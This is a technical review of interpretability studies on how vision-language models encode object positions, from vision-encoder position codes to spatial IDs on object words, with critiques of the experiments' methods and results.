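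| Action-conditioned probing | No | Only with independent variation | No |
| Action-conditioned steering | No | Only with independent variation | Yes for the edited activations, over a full rollout; an edit at the action head does not show that a position code is used |

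## Object layout in the vision encoder

To answer that a cup is to the right of a plate, a VLM has to track where each object is in the picture. The vision encoder does this by giving every patch of the picture a position code. In most of the open models researchers have tested, left-right answers depend mainly on this code and only a little on the language model's own numbering of the image tokens.

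### How patches get a position

Encoders mostly use either learned position vectors or rotary encoding. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, compare them through the attention score, which determines how much patch i takes in from patch j. Let x_i be the vector for patch i, and let W_Q and W_K be the matrices that turn patches into queries and keys. A learned encoding adds a vector p_i to each patch, with a different vector for each place on the grid:

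score_ij ∝ [W_Q(x_i + p_i)]ᵀ W_K(x_j + p_j)

Rotary encoding instead rotates the queries and keys by angles θ, so the score depends only on the difference between the two patches' angles:

score_ij ∝ (W_Q x_i)ᵀ R(θ_j − θ_i) W_K x_j

CLIP and SigLIP2 encode each image patch's position with a learned vector. The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL uses rotations instead, some of which depend on the patch's row and others on its column.

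Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, looked for position codes inside trained encoders. In encoders with learned vectors, they used a sparse autoencoder to find about 20 position features, most of which fire on a band of one or two neighbouring rows or columns. Together the bands cover the grid in order. In one encoder, a probe identified a patch's exact place among 196 with 99.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 22.9% when the researchers set the position features to zero, compared with 99.1% when they zeroed random features instead.

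The rotary encoders had no such features. Their position information arises inside attention, and switching off the row rotations removed information about a patch's row but left information about its column almost intact. Rotations give only the offset between two patches, so the network also needs a fixed reference point to determine absolute position. After four layers, probes read the row and column of patches at the edge of the image with 95–100% accuracy, but only 14–56% for interior patches. Mannes and colleagues conclude that absolute position in these encoders comes from the edge of the image.

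The code therefore gives positions relative to the picture's edges. This isn't quite the camera frame, because cropping a photograph moves its edges without moving the camera. Shi and colleagues took two overlapping crops of one photograph and compared the tokens for identical pixels. In the encoder DINOv3, the similarity (1 would mean identical directions) fell from 0.93 to 0.66 as the offset between the crops grew from one step to three. Some of this drop may come from the parts that the crops don't share, because attention mixes information from them into every token. The effect also varies greatly between encoders, and in BEiT, which encodes only relative positions, the similarity stayed above 0.999.

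### What reaches the language model

The language model gives the projected image tokens its own position codes, so a VLM could tell left from right using the encoder's position codes, the language model's, or the order of the tokens.

In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the codes one at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On What'sUp, a set of photographs of household objects in controlled arrangements, shuffling the encoder's code reduced the score from 86.7 to 9.0. Shuffling the language model's horizontal and vertical codes reduced it only to 80.8. Neither change much reduced the score on questions about objects' attributes.

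A shuffle shows that the model needs the code, but not that the code determines which side the model names. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* by mirroring only the column numbers in the encoder and leaving every pixel in place. If the code determines the side, the model should answer as if the picture had been flipped left to right. On 383 left-right questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the flipped-picture answer 93% of the time, Qwen3-VL-4B 90% and InternVL3-2B 84%. Without the edit, the models gave that answer only 6–20% of the time.

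Mirroring the language model's column codes changed at most 2.8% of the answers that a model had given correctly for both the original and the flipped picture. This is a weak test in Qwen2.5-VL because the edit barely changes the rotation angles. In InternVL3-2B, the edit changes the angles substantially but still has almost no effect on the answers. A possible explanation, from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), is that image tokens are such long vectors that they outweigh the position cues inside the language model.

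Disruption explains part of the mirror result, because with only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes an answer flips it. Shifting the columns by half the picture's width also changed 78–84% of answers. Random shuffles changed 17–44% of answers when they kept the order of the two objects, and 19 to 31 percentage points more when they happened to reverse it. What'sUp is a stricter test because it has four options (left, right, on and under), and mirroring moved 72–95% of its left-right answers to the opposite side.

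In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the code in just four of the encoder's 32 layers worked as well as mirroring it in all of them. In these four layers, every patch can attend to every other. Mirroring the code in only the last of the four produced about three quarters of the effect.

Averaging over image tokens can hide this information. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports that probes on averaged image tokens identified directions with only 59–67% accuracy, compared with 77–94% at the token where the model determines its answer. The paper infers that the language model assembles the direction late rather than taking it directly from the image tokens. But averaging mixes tokens from the left and right of the picture, so a low score does not show that individual tokens lack position information.

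### Swapping encoders

If the encoder supplies the layout, a different encoder or position code might improve spatial answers. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, compared versions of the VLM LLaVA-1.5 with four encoders, each with and without an additional two-dimensional rotary encoding. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match whole pictures with captions. SigLIP2 adds training objectives for parts of the picture, and AIMv2 learned to generate image patches and text piece by piece. The table gives scores in percent, without and then with the additional encoding.

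| Encoder | CV-Bench 2D (relations and counting) | VSR (is a spatial sentence true?) | TopViewRS (maps seen from above) | CountBenchQA (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0 → 44.3 | 55.8 → 57.2 | 38.4 → 28.3 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 41.2 → 42.5 | 54.9 → 57.7 | 34.9 → 29.5 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 37.1 → 33.0 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 33.9 → 33.8 | 73.9 → 71.9 |

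Changing the encoder improves counting most, with AIMv2 scoring 27 points higher than CLIP. On CV-Bench, the ordinary CLIP version of LLaVA is ahead of the AIMv2 version in Alam and colleagues' table, although they credit AIMv2 with the best result among their LLaVA versions. The additional encoding raised VSR scores and lowered map-reading and counting scores for all four encoders. Differences of a point or two mean little because each version has only one score and no error bars.

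These mixed results are compatible with the large effects of shuffling and mirroring. CLIP and SigLIP2 already have learned position vectors, so the rotary encoding adds a second position code to one that works. It is also unclear where the researchers added the rotary encoding. Their first paper's conclusion places it in the image encoder, but their follow-up, *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), which reports the same scores, places it in the attention that combines image and text. If the follow-up is right, the experiment changed the part of the model where Cui and colleagues found that position codes matter least.

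### Strips across the background

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the encoder passes on. It tested five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families on pictures of three coloured squares in a row or column. A typical prompt asked for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. It repeated the tests with other shapes, pictures of objects and composite photographs from What'sUp.

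Linear probes, trained only on projected image tokens that covered objects in 90 pictures, classified each token as belonging to the first, second or third object. They were almost perfect on 30 new pictures, but they also fired on empty background when applied to the rest of each picture. With three squares in a row, the probe for the left square fired in a vertical strip above and below it, and with squares in a column the strips were horizontal.

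The strips appear at different depths depending on how the encoder marks position. In Gemma-3-4b, which adds learned vectors at the input, the strips are present before the first attention layer. A probe at that point gave the correct label a probability of 0.90 on background in the same column as the object and 0.20 elsewhere. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which uses rotary encoding, probes at the input performed at chance, and the strips formed over the first five to ten layers.

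The result from Gemma suggests that the strips simply reflect each background token's own position, whereas the researchers describe them as background tokens carrying the order of nearby objects. Before any attention, a background token cannot contain information about a square elsewhere in the picture, so the probe must be reading the token's own column. The squares were always in the same three places, so "second object" and "middle column" were the same label. When the researchers arranged the squares diagonally, the strips became diagonal too, as expected if each token holds a row and a column and the probe combines them.

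To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers patched tokens between two pictures. Suppose the original has a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right, and the other picture has red and blue swapped. They replaced the red square's tokens in the original with the red square's tokens from the other picture, and did the same for blue. Each colour kept its place in the token sequence, but its tokens now came from the opposite side of a picture. If the model relies on the encoder's layout, it should change its answer from red to blue when asked which colour is to the left of green.

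Patching the squares reliably changed the answer only when their strips were patched too. This worked whether the researchers edited the projected tokens or the activations in any layer up to 24 of Qwen2-VL-7B's 28-layer language model. *Where To Look?* (2026) reports a compatible result. In CLIP and six VLMs, the image tokens that most affected the output overlapped only weakly with the object in question.

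However, the two patches differ greatly in size. In Qwen2-VL-7B each square covers 4 of 144 tokens, so the smaller edit replaces 8 tokens and the larger one about 96, or two thirds of the picture. The comparison shows that replacing the squares' tokens alone is not enough, but it does not show that replacing only the background would be, since the larger edit includes the squares. A square with a right-hand code on a background with left-hand codes may give the language model conflicting signals.

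Two of the five models deviate from this pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, patching the projected tokens had no effect, but patching from layer 1 of the language model onwards did. This is consistent with the model's direct connections from the encoder to the language model's early layers. In Pixtral-12B, patching strips worked only in layers 8–17, and the language model seems to compute the order itself. Pixtral was by far the weakest on this task, with 55% correct on the squares, compared with at least 98% for the others.

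### The language model's backup

The researchers then removed the encoder's layout by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square alone in the centre of a picture, and taking the background from an empty picture. Accuracy on the squares fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma. Guessing would give 33%.

The remaining accuracy must come from something else, and the squares still had different positions in the token sequence. Under these conditions, patching the squares alone did change the answer, but only in layers 11–20 of Qwen2-VL-7B. The language model had computed its own order in its middle layers and stored it on the objects' tokens. Cui and colleagues found some evidence of a similar backup. After they removed the encoder's column code, left-right accuracy was close to chance. But on the few questions where two of the models still gave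 answers that matched the picture's geometry, mirroring the language model's token order and position codes changed about 30% of answers.

Patching tests how the model uses this order by copying the activation at the question's last token from a run on one picture into a run on another. In layers 20–22 of Qwen2-VL-7B, the copied activation made the model name the colour of the object at the same place in the new picture's order, such as the third square, whatever that colour was. From layer 23, it made the model name the old picture's colour. The model thus selects an object by its place in the order and then looks up its colour. A separate account links objects to places through spatial IDs, the part of an object word's activation that varies with the object's place in the image.

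### Strengthening the order in photographs

Coloured squares are simpler than photographs, so the researchers also tried to correct the models' errors on COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs with questions about left and right or above and below. They asked each question twice, with the options in both orders, and counted an item as correct only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%. They then steered the models by adding the position probes' directions to every image token, at strengths between 1 and 15.

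Accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.72 in Gemma-3-4b and from 0.60 to 0.82 in Qwen2-VL-2B. The edit corrected 40% of failures in Gemma and 55% in Qwen, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions.

The researchers calculated these figures using the best strength for each photograph, which requires knowing the answer, and assumed that the edit spoils no correct answers. With one strength for all photographs, accuracy was 0.65 and 0.77. When they fixed the strength at 6 and retested every item, Qwen2-VL-2B reached 0.71, but Gemma only 0.54. In Gemma, the edit corrected about 47 items and spoiled about 43. Asking Qwen2-VL-2B to reason step by step gave an accuracy of 0.75, better than the fixed edit, but the same prompt made Gemma less accurate.

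The random directions had the same choice of strengths, so the comparison is still good evidence that the probe directions are special. It is less clear that the edit amplifies the layout, because the paper's formula adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the differences between left and right tokens unchanged. Any improvement must come from how later layers process the shifted tokens.

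### Order, columns or distances

A metric code would give distances, such as 20 cm to the right, while an ordinal code would give only ranks, such as second from the left. The researchers favour an ordinal code partly because of the earlier result that a left/right probe's direction also corrects errors about above and below. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the left/right direction corrected 33% of these errors, almost as many as the vertical probe's own direction (35%). This could reflect ranks that both axes share, or a more general effect of the edit on spatial questions, since the edit treats all tokens alike.

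A better test in the same paper separates a square's rank in the row from its column in the image. The researchers shifted the row so that the same column held the third square in one layout and the first in the other. A probe trained on both layouts learned to tell these cases apart, which it could not have done from the column alone, so the encoder does represent rank. But a probe trained on one layout had learned columns and mostly failed on the other layout, with at most 10% correct in Gemma and 33–60% in Qwen2-VL-7B. Patching also gave a mixed result. When rank and column predicted different colours after an edit, the model gave both colours substantial probability. The backup order in the language model, by contrast, was based almost entirely on rank.

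This code counts as a spatial frame if it records columns and rows, which have an origin at the picture's edge, two axes and a unit, the patch. Ranks would not qualify, because they have a direction but no fixed origin or unit. The same spot can be "first" or "third" depending on what else is in the picture.

Suppose a plate lies directly ahead of the camera, 20 cm to the left of the cup from the earlier example. The plate appears at the centre of the image and the cup 100 pixels to the right. After the camera turns 5° to its right, the plate appears about 44 pixels left of centre and the cup about 55 pixels right of it. Each has moved by between one and two of Qwen2-VL's 28-pixel tokens, so a column code changes, but their left-to-right ranks do not. Ranks are enough to answer "which is on the left?" before and after the turn, and reversing them gives the answer for somebody facing the camera.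 They are not enough to work out the view from the side of the table, which requires depth, or how far a robot should reach. The conversion p' = Rp + t cannot be applied to ranks because it needs coordinates.

Depth is the main thing missing from a code of rows and columns, and VLMs partly infer it from the rows. On a table or floor, things farther away usually appear higher in the picture. Cui and colleagues mirrored the encoder's row numbers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and asked it about the depth of objects in photographs. The mirroring changed 51% of the answers that had followed the "higher means farther" rule and 17% of those that had gone against it. Shuffling the rows had a similar but weaker effect, so the result shows that the model's use of the rule depends on an intact row code, but not that the model reads mirrored rows as mirrored depths. The rule held for about 85% of the photographs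 in which it gave a clear prediction, but it fails in cases such as a cup on a high shelf close to the camera.

Vertical position in the image may also explain why strengthening the probe directions for "in front" and "behind" corrected 76% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on What'sUp, compared with 27% for random directions. An object in front of another on a table usually appears lower in the image, so the probe could succeed without any encoding of distance from the camera.

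## How locations become attached to words in the language model

The vision encoder gives each patch of a picture a position. To answer a question such as "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?", the language model has to connect the words "cup" and "plate" with places in the picture. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that the model adds a vector for the object's place, called the spatial ID, to the activation of the object's word. If they are right, the tokens that carry the question's meaning also carry positions from the picture, so a code shared by pictures and sentences could plausibly form there.

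### Swapping a picture with its mirror image

Kang and colleagues began by tracing where a VLM holds information about left and right at each layer. They ran the model on a photograph with a question, then on the mirror image with the same question. At one layer, they copied activations from the mirrored run into the original run and let the model finish. The activations came from the image tokens, all the text tokens, or only the words for the objects. When a model split a long word into pieces, such as "therm" and "ometer", they used the last piece.

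They measured the effect as

belief shift = (ℓ_original − ℓ_swapped) / (ℓ_original − ℓ_mirrored)

where ℓ is the log probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph. A value of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and 1 means that the model answers as if it had seen the mirror image. If ℓ is −0.2 for the original, −2.2 for the mirror image and −1.2 after the swap, the belief shift is 0.5.

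Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth, while the effect of swapping the text tokens grew. Swapping only the object words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. In those layers, the object words therefore contain information that differs between a picture and its mirror image and affects the answer.

As a control, the researchers changed the picture's colours instead of mirroring it. The belief shift jumped between about −20 and 20. This control is not very informative, because new colours barely change the answer to a left-right question, so the formula for the belief shift divides by a number close to zero.

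The copied activations may also contain more than locations. When the model processes "plate" in "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?", it has already processed the picture, the word "cup" and both possible answers. It could therefore have computed that the cup is on the left and stored that conclusion in the activations for "plate". The researchers had to isolate the location from any such conclusion.

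### Extracting a spatial ID

They did this by subtraction. They placed pairs of rendered objects on a 4 × 4 grid over random backgrounds, in every arrangement and in four sizes, which made 86,400 images. For object o in grid cell (i, j), let φ(o; i, j) be the activation of the object's word at a given layer. Subtracting the object's average over all 16 cells removes what the word means and leaves what depends on the place:

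Δ_o(i, j) = φ(o; i, j) − (1/16) Σ φ(o; i', j')

The spatial ID Δ(i, j) is the average of Δ_o(i, j) over all objects. The following example uses invented numbers, a 2 × 2 grid and activations with only two entries.

| Object's place | "cup" | "cup" minus its average (6.0, 2.0) | "plate" | "plate" minus its average (1.0, 5.0) | Spatial ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (4.8, 3.2) | (−1.2, 1.2) | (0.2, 5.8) | (−0.8, 0.8) | (−1, 1) |
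| Top right | (7.0, 3.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | (2.0, 6.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | (1, 1) |
| Bottom left | (5.0, 1.0) | (−1.0, −1.0) | (0.0, 4.0) | (−1.0, −1.0) | (−1, −1) |
| Bottom right | (7.2, 0.8) | (1.2, −1.2) | (1.8, 4.2) | (0.8, −0.8) | (1, −1) |

The horizontal axis is the average difference between IDs in the same row, right minus left, which is (2, 0) here. The vertical axis, top minus bottom, is (0, 2). Adding the horizontal axis to the activation of a cup at the top left gives (6.8, 3.2), close to the actual activation of a cup at the top right.

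In the middle layers of real models, the 16 IDs formed an approximate grid when projected onto these two axes. The activations for the words "left" and "right" were each closer to the IDs from that side of the grid. The IDs were similar when the question was only whether the picture contained the two objects, so the model attaches them to words even when the question isn't about positions. In some models, however, the horizontal and vertical axes were strongly correlated, which could make those models confuse the two directions.

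The grid could also appear if the model stored only an object's position relative to the other object with its word, rather than its column and row. Each picture contained two objects. Across all arrangements, the other object is further right in 12 of 15 cases when the first is in column one, 8 of 15 in column two, 4 of 15 in column three and none in column four. A code that recorded only "left of the other object" or "right of the other object" would therefore also average out to four evenly spaced columns. Keeping one object in place while moving the other from one side of it to the other would show which kind of code the model uses.

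### How attention could write the ID

Kang and colleagues also sketch why such IDs would arise. An attention head updates the activation r of the word "cup" by adding a weighted sum over the image patches:

r ← r + W_out Σ_p a_p W_V x_p

Here x_p is the vector for patch p, a_p is the share of the word's attention that goes to it, and W_V and W_out are the head's matrices. The sketch makes two assumptions. Each patch vector is the sum of its content s_p, a position code Eψ(p) and a small remainder, where the matrix E translates the code ψ(p) into the model's space. And nearly all the word's attention goes to the patch p* that shows the cup. The sum then reduces to W_out W_V x_p*. Subtracting the average over all the cup's places removes the word's meaning and the cup's appearance, which do not depend on the place, and leaves

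Δ(p*) ≈ M(ψ(p*) − ψ̄), with M = W_out W_V E

where ψ̄ is the average position code. The ID would thus be a linear copy of the image's position code. A weighted sum of its entries would be enough to favour "left" over "right".

To test this, the researchers fitted a linear map from position codes to spatial IDs. With three dimensions, it explained 85% of the variance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 87% in LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B and 90% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With two dimensions, it explained only 46–61%. They calculated these figures on the same IDs they used for the fit, and any code that varies smoothly with row and column would fit well. The result is therefore compatible with copying but does not show that attention did the copying.

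If the sketch is right, a spatial ID inherits the encoder's picture-based frame and changes whenever the camera turns.

### Pushing an object to the other side

To test whether models use spatial IDs, Kang and colleagues edited the object words in questions about 100 real photographs. They added the ID of a new place and subtracted the ID of its mirror image in the same row. IDs from further right made "right" more likely, and IDs from further left did the same for "left".

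They then tried to reverse the answers of 11 models from the LLaVA, LLaMA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. The edit changed which of the two answers was more likely on about 64% of the questions in the median model, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of equal length. They reported results from the three layers where the IDs worked best in each model, and used the same layers for the random vectors. This favours the IDs somewhat, but is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

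The size of the push is a bigger problem. The researchers scaled each ID to α = 5 times the length of the word's own activation, arguing that subtracting the opposing ID readjusts the length. But IDs for places on opposite sides have opposite horizontal parts, so subtracting one from the other makes the horizontal push larger. In the invented example, the activation of the cup at the top left has length 5.8, so each ID gets length 28.8, and the edit that moves the cup to the right adds (40.8, 0). The result is (45.6, 3.2), whereas a real cup at the top right gives (7.0, 3.0). Language models usually rescale activations before each layer processes them, which removes the excess length but leaves an activation that represents almost entirely the location and very little of the cup.

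Such a push shows that later layers can turn this direction into the word "left" or "right", but not that IDs of normal size decide the answer. A push this large can also reverse answers when applied to the wrong words. When the researchers applied object IDs to the words "left" and "right" in the question, they reversed 48% of answers in two Qwen models, compared with 72% and 81% when they edited the object words.

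Other results make it more plausible that the model normally uses this location information. The mirror swap copied activations that the model itself had produced, so their size was natural. In LLaVA, horizontal pushes didn't change answers about "above" and "below", and vertical pushes didn't change answers about "left" and "right". When the researchers asked whether two objects were near each other or far apart, pushing one object sideways made "far" more likely if the push widened the gap and "near" more likely if it closed the gap.

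For example, when the plate was on the left, a push to the right moved the cup away from the plate and made the model favour "far". A model that only associated the pushed vector with the word "right" would not behave this way. A more direct test would combine the two methods by taking the activation from the mirrored run and copying only the part along the horizontal axis, without rescaling it.

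### Finding out why a model fails

Kang and colleagues used spatial IDs to study the errors of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B. They projected the activations of both object words onto the axes and checked whether the difference between the projections matched the objects' true positions. In both models, wrong answers tended to come with wrong IDs, so the later, purely linguistic stage seems to have relied on the location it received.

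They then blurred either the object or one of four other regions of the photograph. Relative to blurring the object, blurring other regions had a larger effect when LLaVA answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, which suggests that its vision encoder had not found the object. LLaMA showed no such difference, so the researchers attribute its errors to the step that transfers locations from image to words. In a test on synthetic images, inserting correct IDs at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13.4%, which supports the diagnosis for that model. LLaMA gained only about 1% from insertions in its middle layers, but it had fewer errors to correct.

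Spatial IDs have two dimensions, which leaves no separate dimension for depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, vertical pushes that made "above" more likely also made "in front" more likely, and pushes that favoured "below" also favoured "behind". This is the reverse of the "higher means farther" rule. Kang and colleagues describe the direction inconsistently, since one passage pairs "above" with "behind". Either way, height and depth share an axis in this model, so it may answer a question about one based on the other.

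The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2-2B on synthetic pictures with an additional loss that rewarded correct spatial IDs on object words at layer 11. After 3,200 steps, the model's score on the photographs of COCO-spatial had risen from 77% to 91%, compared with 85% for a model trained without this loss. They trained only weights in the last six blocks of the vision encoder, so the improvement on the words must have come from better information in the image tokens.

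### Temporal IDs

Video models seem to attach times to words in a similar way. Kang and colleagues reversed the order of a video's frames instead of mirroring a picture, and again found that object words had an effect in the middle layers, though it was noisier. They used the same subtraction to extract temporal IDs from synthetic eight-frame videos. In LLaVA-Video, the activation for "before" was closer to the IDs of early frames than the activation for "after" was, and adding IDs from later frames made "after" more likely.

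The last frames often lay far from the others, so the code does not represent time at even intervals. The researchers suggest this is because training questions often depend mainly on how a video ends. Two of the three models they examined receive the video's length and number of frames as text, without an explicit time code, so position codes cannot be the only source of such IDs.

### From a word to a place and back to a colour

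Some questions require the model to identify an object from its location. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) studies how VLMs do this by having them complete descriptions. Suppose a picture shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the prompt is "There is an orange triangle and a". To continue with "purple", the model has to work out which object the prompt has already mentioned. Assouel and colleagues propose that it does so with position IDs, vectors that represent an object's location regardless of what the object is.

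Researchers identified three groups of attention heads. ID retrieval heads match "orange triangle" to the object in the picture and attach the ID of its location to those words. ID selection heads then select the ID of the object still missing from the text, and feature retrieval heads use that ID to retrieve "purple" from the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, these groups lie mainly in layers 12–16, 18–19 and 20–27, respectively.

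The evidence comes from patching single heads. The researchers swapped the two triangles in the picture and copied a retrieval head's output at the words "orange triangle" from that run into the original one. This gave the words the purple triangle's location. The model should then treat the purple triangle as already mentioned and say "orange" again. Copying a selection head's output at the last token should cause the same error. To find the feature heads, the researchers changed the second triangle's colour to pink and checked which heads made the model say "pink" when patched. They scored each head by how far patching it shifted the model's preference towards the predicted answer.

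*Visual symbolic mechanisms* also reports tests on realistic computer-generated scenes with two animals. Replacing one position ID with another redirected the answer in more than 79% of cases for each group of heads in all seven models, at the best settings for the number of heads and the size of the edit. A blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, reports reproducing most but not all of the paper's results.

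Errors in the IDs may explain why VLMs mix up objects that look alike. In an earlier version by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), Qwen2-VL-7B completed descriptions of nine objects with 99% accuracy when the objects had distinct colours and shapes, and 89% when they had colours and shapes in common. Replacing the last token's activation at layer 18 with an average for the same place, taken from the pictures of distinct objects, raised the lower figure to 94%. With 16 objects, the same edit raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% for distinct objects.

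Position IDs seem to record an object's place within a group more than its place in the picture. Assouel and colleagues arranged four objects in a 2 × 2 block and moved the block around a 3 × 3 grid, so the central cell was sometimes the block's top left corner and sometimes its bottom right. In the Qwen models, the activations at the last token followed an object's place within the block. This tendency was weaker in the LLaVA models. Like ranks, such a relative code is not a spatial frame in the full sense. The result also makes the ambiguity in Kang and colleagues' grid more serious, because their IDs could be relative too.

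### Is an exact location necessary?

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a VLM has to locate objects precisely to say how they are arranged. They used 614 photographs from What'sUp, with four possible answers per question. Before passing the image tokens to the language model, they replaced those covering one object with an average token that contained no information about the picture. They then asked the model either to give the coordinates of a box around an object or to name the spatial relation between the two objects. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The target is the object whose position the question asks about, and the reference is the object it is compared with.

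| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Box around target | Box around reference | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 4.2 | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and a border of one token | 6.7 | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Random tokens | 6.7 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 94.5 |
| Reference | 6.5 | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and a border of one token | 10.2 | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
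| Random tokens | 10.2 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 95.1 |

Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw the box but almost always named the relation. The study's two LLaVA models provide little additional evidence, because the smaller one scored 24.8% on relations, no better than guessing, and the larger one scored only 40%.

The result shows that the model can say "left" without the object's exact outline, but not that it can do so without the object's location. By this point the encoder has already spread information to neighbouring tokens, and the average tokens leave an obvious gap where the object was. Liu and colleagues also removed only one object at a time, so if the remaining object in a two-object picture is on the right, the missing one is probably on the left.

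Their other main experiment points to the same limits. In every layer, they blocked all tokens after the image from attending to the objects' tokens. This harmed answers about relations more than blocking attention to random tokens did, so the model does use information from those positions, though it can do without their original content.

Drawing boxes and naming relations also rely on partly different attention heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ten most important heads for each task had only two in common. But switching off the heads for drawing boxes also reduced accuracy at naming relations, so the two tasks are not independent.

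### Object words or image tokens?

According to Kang and colleagues, the object words carry the location code that the model uses. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* instead reports that the dominant signal is in the image tokens, including those for strips of background. The two papers also seem to disagree about how late in the model the image tokens matter. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, image tokens lost their influence after the middle layers, whereas patching the strips in Qwen2-VL-7B still changed answers at layer 24 of 28.

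Much of this disagreement could come from differences in the questions the studies ask. Kang and colleagues name two objects and ask for the relation between them. Once both words carry a location, the model no longer needs the image. The other study asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one. The question does not name that square, so no word can carry its location, and the model has to return to the image tokens for the colour. The layers where the studies found each step fit this explanation. Both models in the table have 28 layers.

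| Step | Layers | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position is most readable from image tokens | around 10 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Probes (Liu and colleagues) |
| Words for objects receive a location | 12–16 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Patching heads (Assouel and colleagues) |
| The last token selects a place | 18–19 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Patching heads (Assouel and colleagues) |
| The correct relation becomes readable at the last token | after 19 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Applying the model's output layer early (Liu and colleagues) |
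| The last token fetches a colour from the image | 20–27 | Qwen2-VL-7B | Patching heads (Assouel and colleagues) |

Both accounts can therefore be true at different layers. The encoder would supply the layout, and words would receive locations from it in the middle of the language model. The result of amplifying position directions in the image tokens also fits this explanation, because that edit comes before any word has received a location. Kang and colleagues' training experiment fits too, because it improved the IDs on words by changing only the encoder.

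Two results for Qwen2-VL-7B are harder to reconcile. In the earlier version of their paper, Assouel and colleagues made the model answer with another object's colour in 93–99% of cases by editing only the tokens that covered the objects, in layers 21–28. But in the same model, patching the squares without their strips did not reliably change the answer at any layer. The first experiment edited the keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attract attention, and used questions about the colour of a named shape. The second replaced whole activations and used questions about a relation. Nobody has yet run both edits on the same question.

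It is also unclear whether the object words are the main route to a left-right answer or one of several. The *Dual Mechanisms* experiments patched image tokens and the last token, but not the words in between. Kang and colleagues changed the words, but the last token could still attend to the image directly. Liu and colleagues blocked both routes at once.

An experiment could separate the routes by showing a model the mirrored picture while keeping the object words' activations in every layer fixed at their values from the original picture. If the answer matched the original picture, the words would be the main route, whereas an answer matching the mirrored picture would mean the last token was getting the layout from elsewhere. A second run would block the object words, but not the last token, from attending to the image, to test whether the model can answer without locations on words. Both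 runs would also have to control for the other words in the question, which could relay the same information. If the timings in the table are right, answers about left and right should depend on the object words, and answers about colour should depend on the picture.

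## Whether text and images lead to the same spatial representation

When a VLM processes a picture with a cup on the left, it seems to attach that location to the word "cup". Given a written description of the same scene, it could attach the same location to the word, or it could store described and pictured positions in unrelated ways.

### The direct test

Researchers could test this by presenting each of many layouts twice, once as a picture and once in words. For example, a cup might stand in any cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and the description would give its column and row. The same question would follow both versions, and the researchers would record the model's activation at the word "cup" in that question. Because the question is identical, any difference in that activation has to come from the picture or description before it.

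Researchers would train a probe to read the cup's column and row from the model's activations on descriptions and test it on pictures, then do the reverse. Some descriptions should only imply the position, as in "the plate is in the first column and the cup is two columns further along", so that the probe cannot succeed by detecting the word "right". The researchers would also run the model on a description with the cup on the right, and copy the part of the activation that holds the position into a run on a picture with the cup on the left. If the model uses one code for both, it should then answer as if the cup in the picture were on the right, even when the question does not name a side, such as which object is closest to the cup.

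No published study appears to have run this whole test, but several have run parts of it. *SpatialProbe* reads positions from both the image tokens and the object words of VLMs, but trains a separate probe for each. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* transfers probes between two sets of photographs, and from horizontal to vertical arrangements, but not from text to images.

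*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) computed steering vectors from the text-only language model on which a VLM is built, then used them to steer the VLM on visual tasks. Accuracy on spatial relations in CV-Bench rose by up to 7.3%. This doesn't establish that text and images share a position code, because a vector that improved the processing of spatial relations in general would have the same effect. Evidence for a shared code would be a text vector for "right" that makes the model judge objects to be further right, even when that is wrong.

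### What language models build from text alone

Text and images can share a representation of position only if the model forms one from text. Tehenan and colleagues probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a text-only model, using sentences that combined 61 household objects with six spatial relations. Their probes recovered the relations almost perfectly, and the researchers also examined the geometry of the probes' directions.

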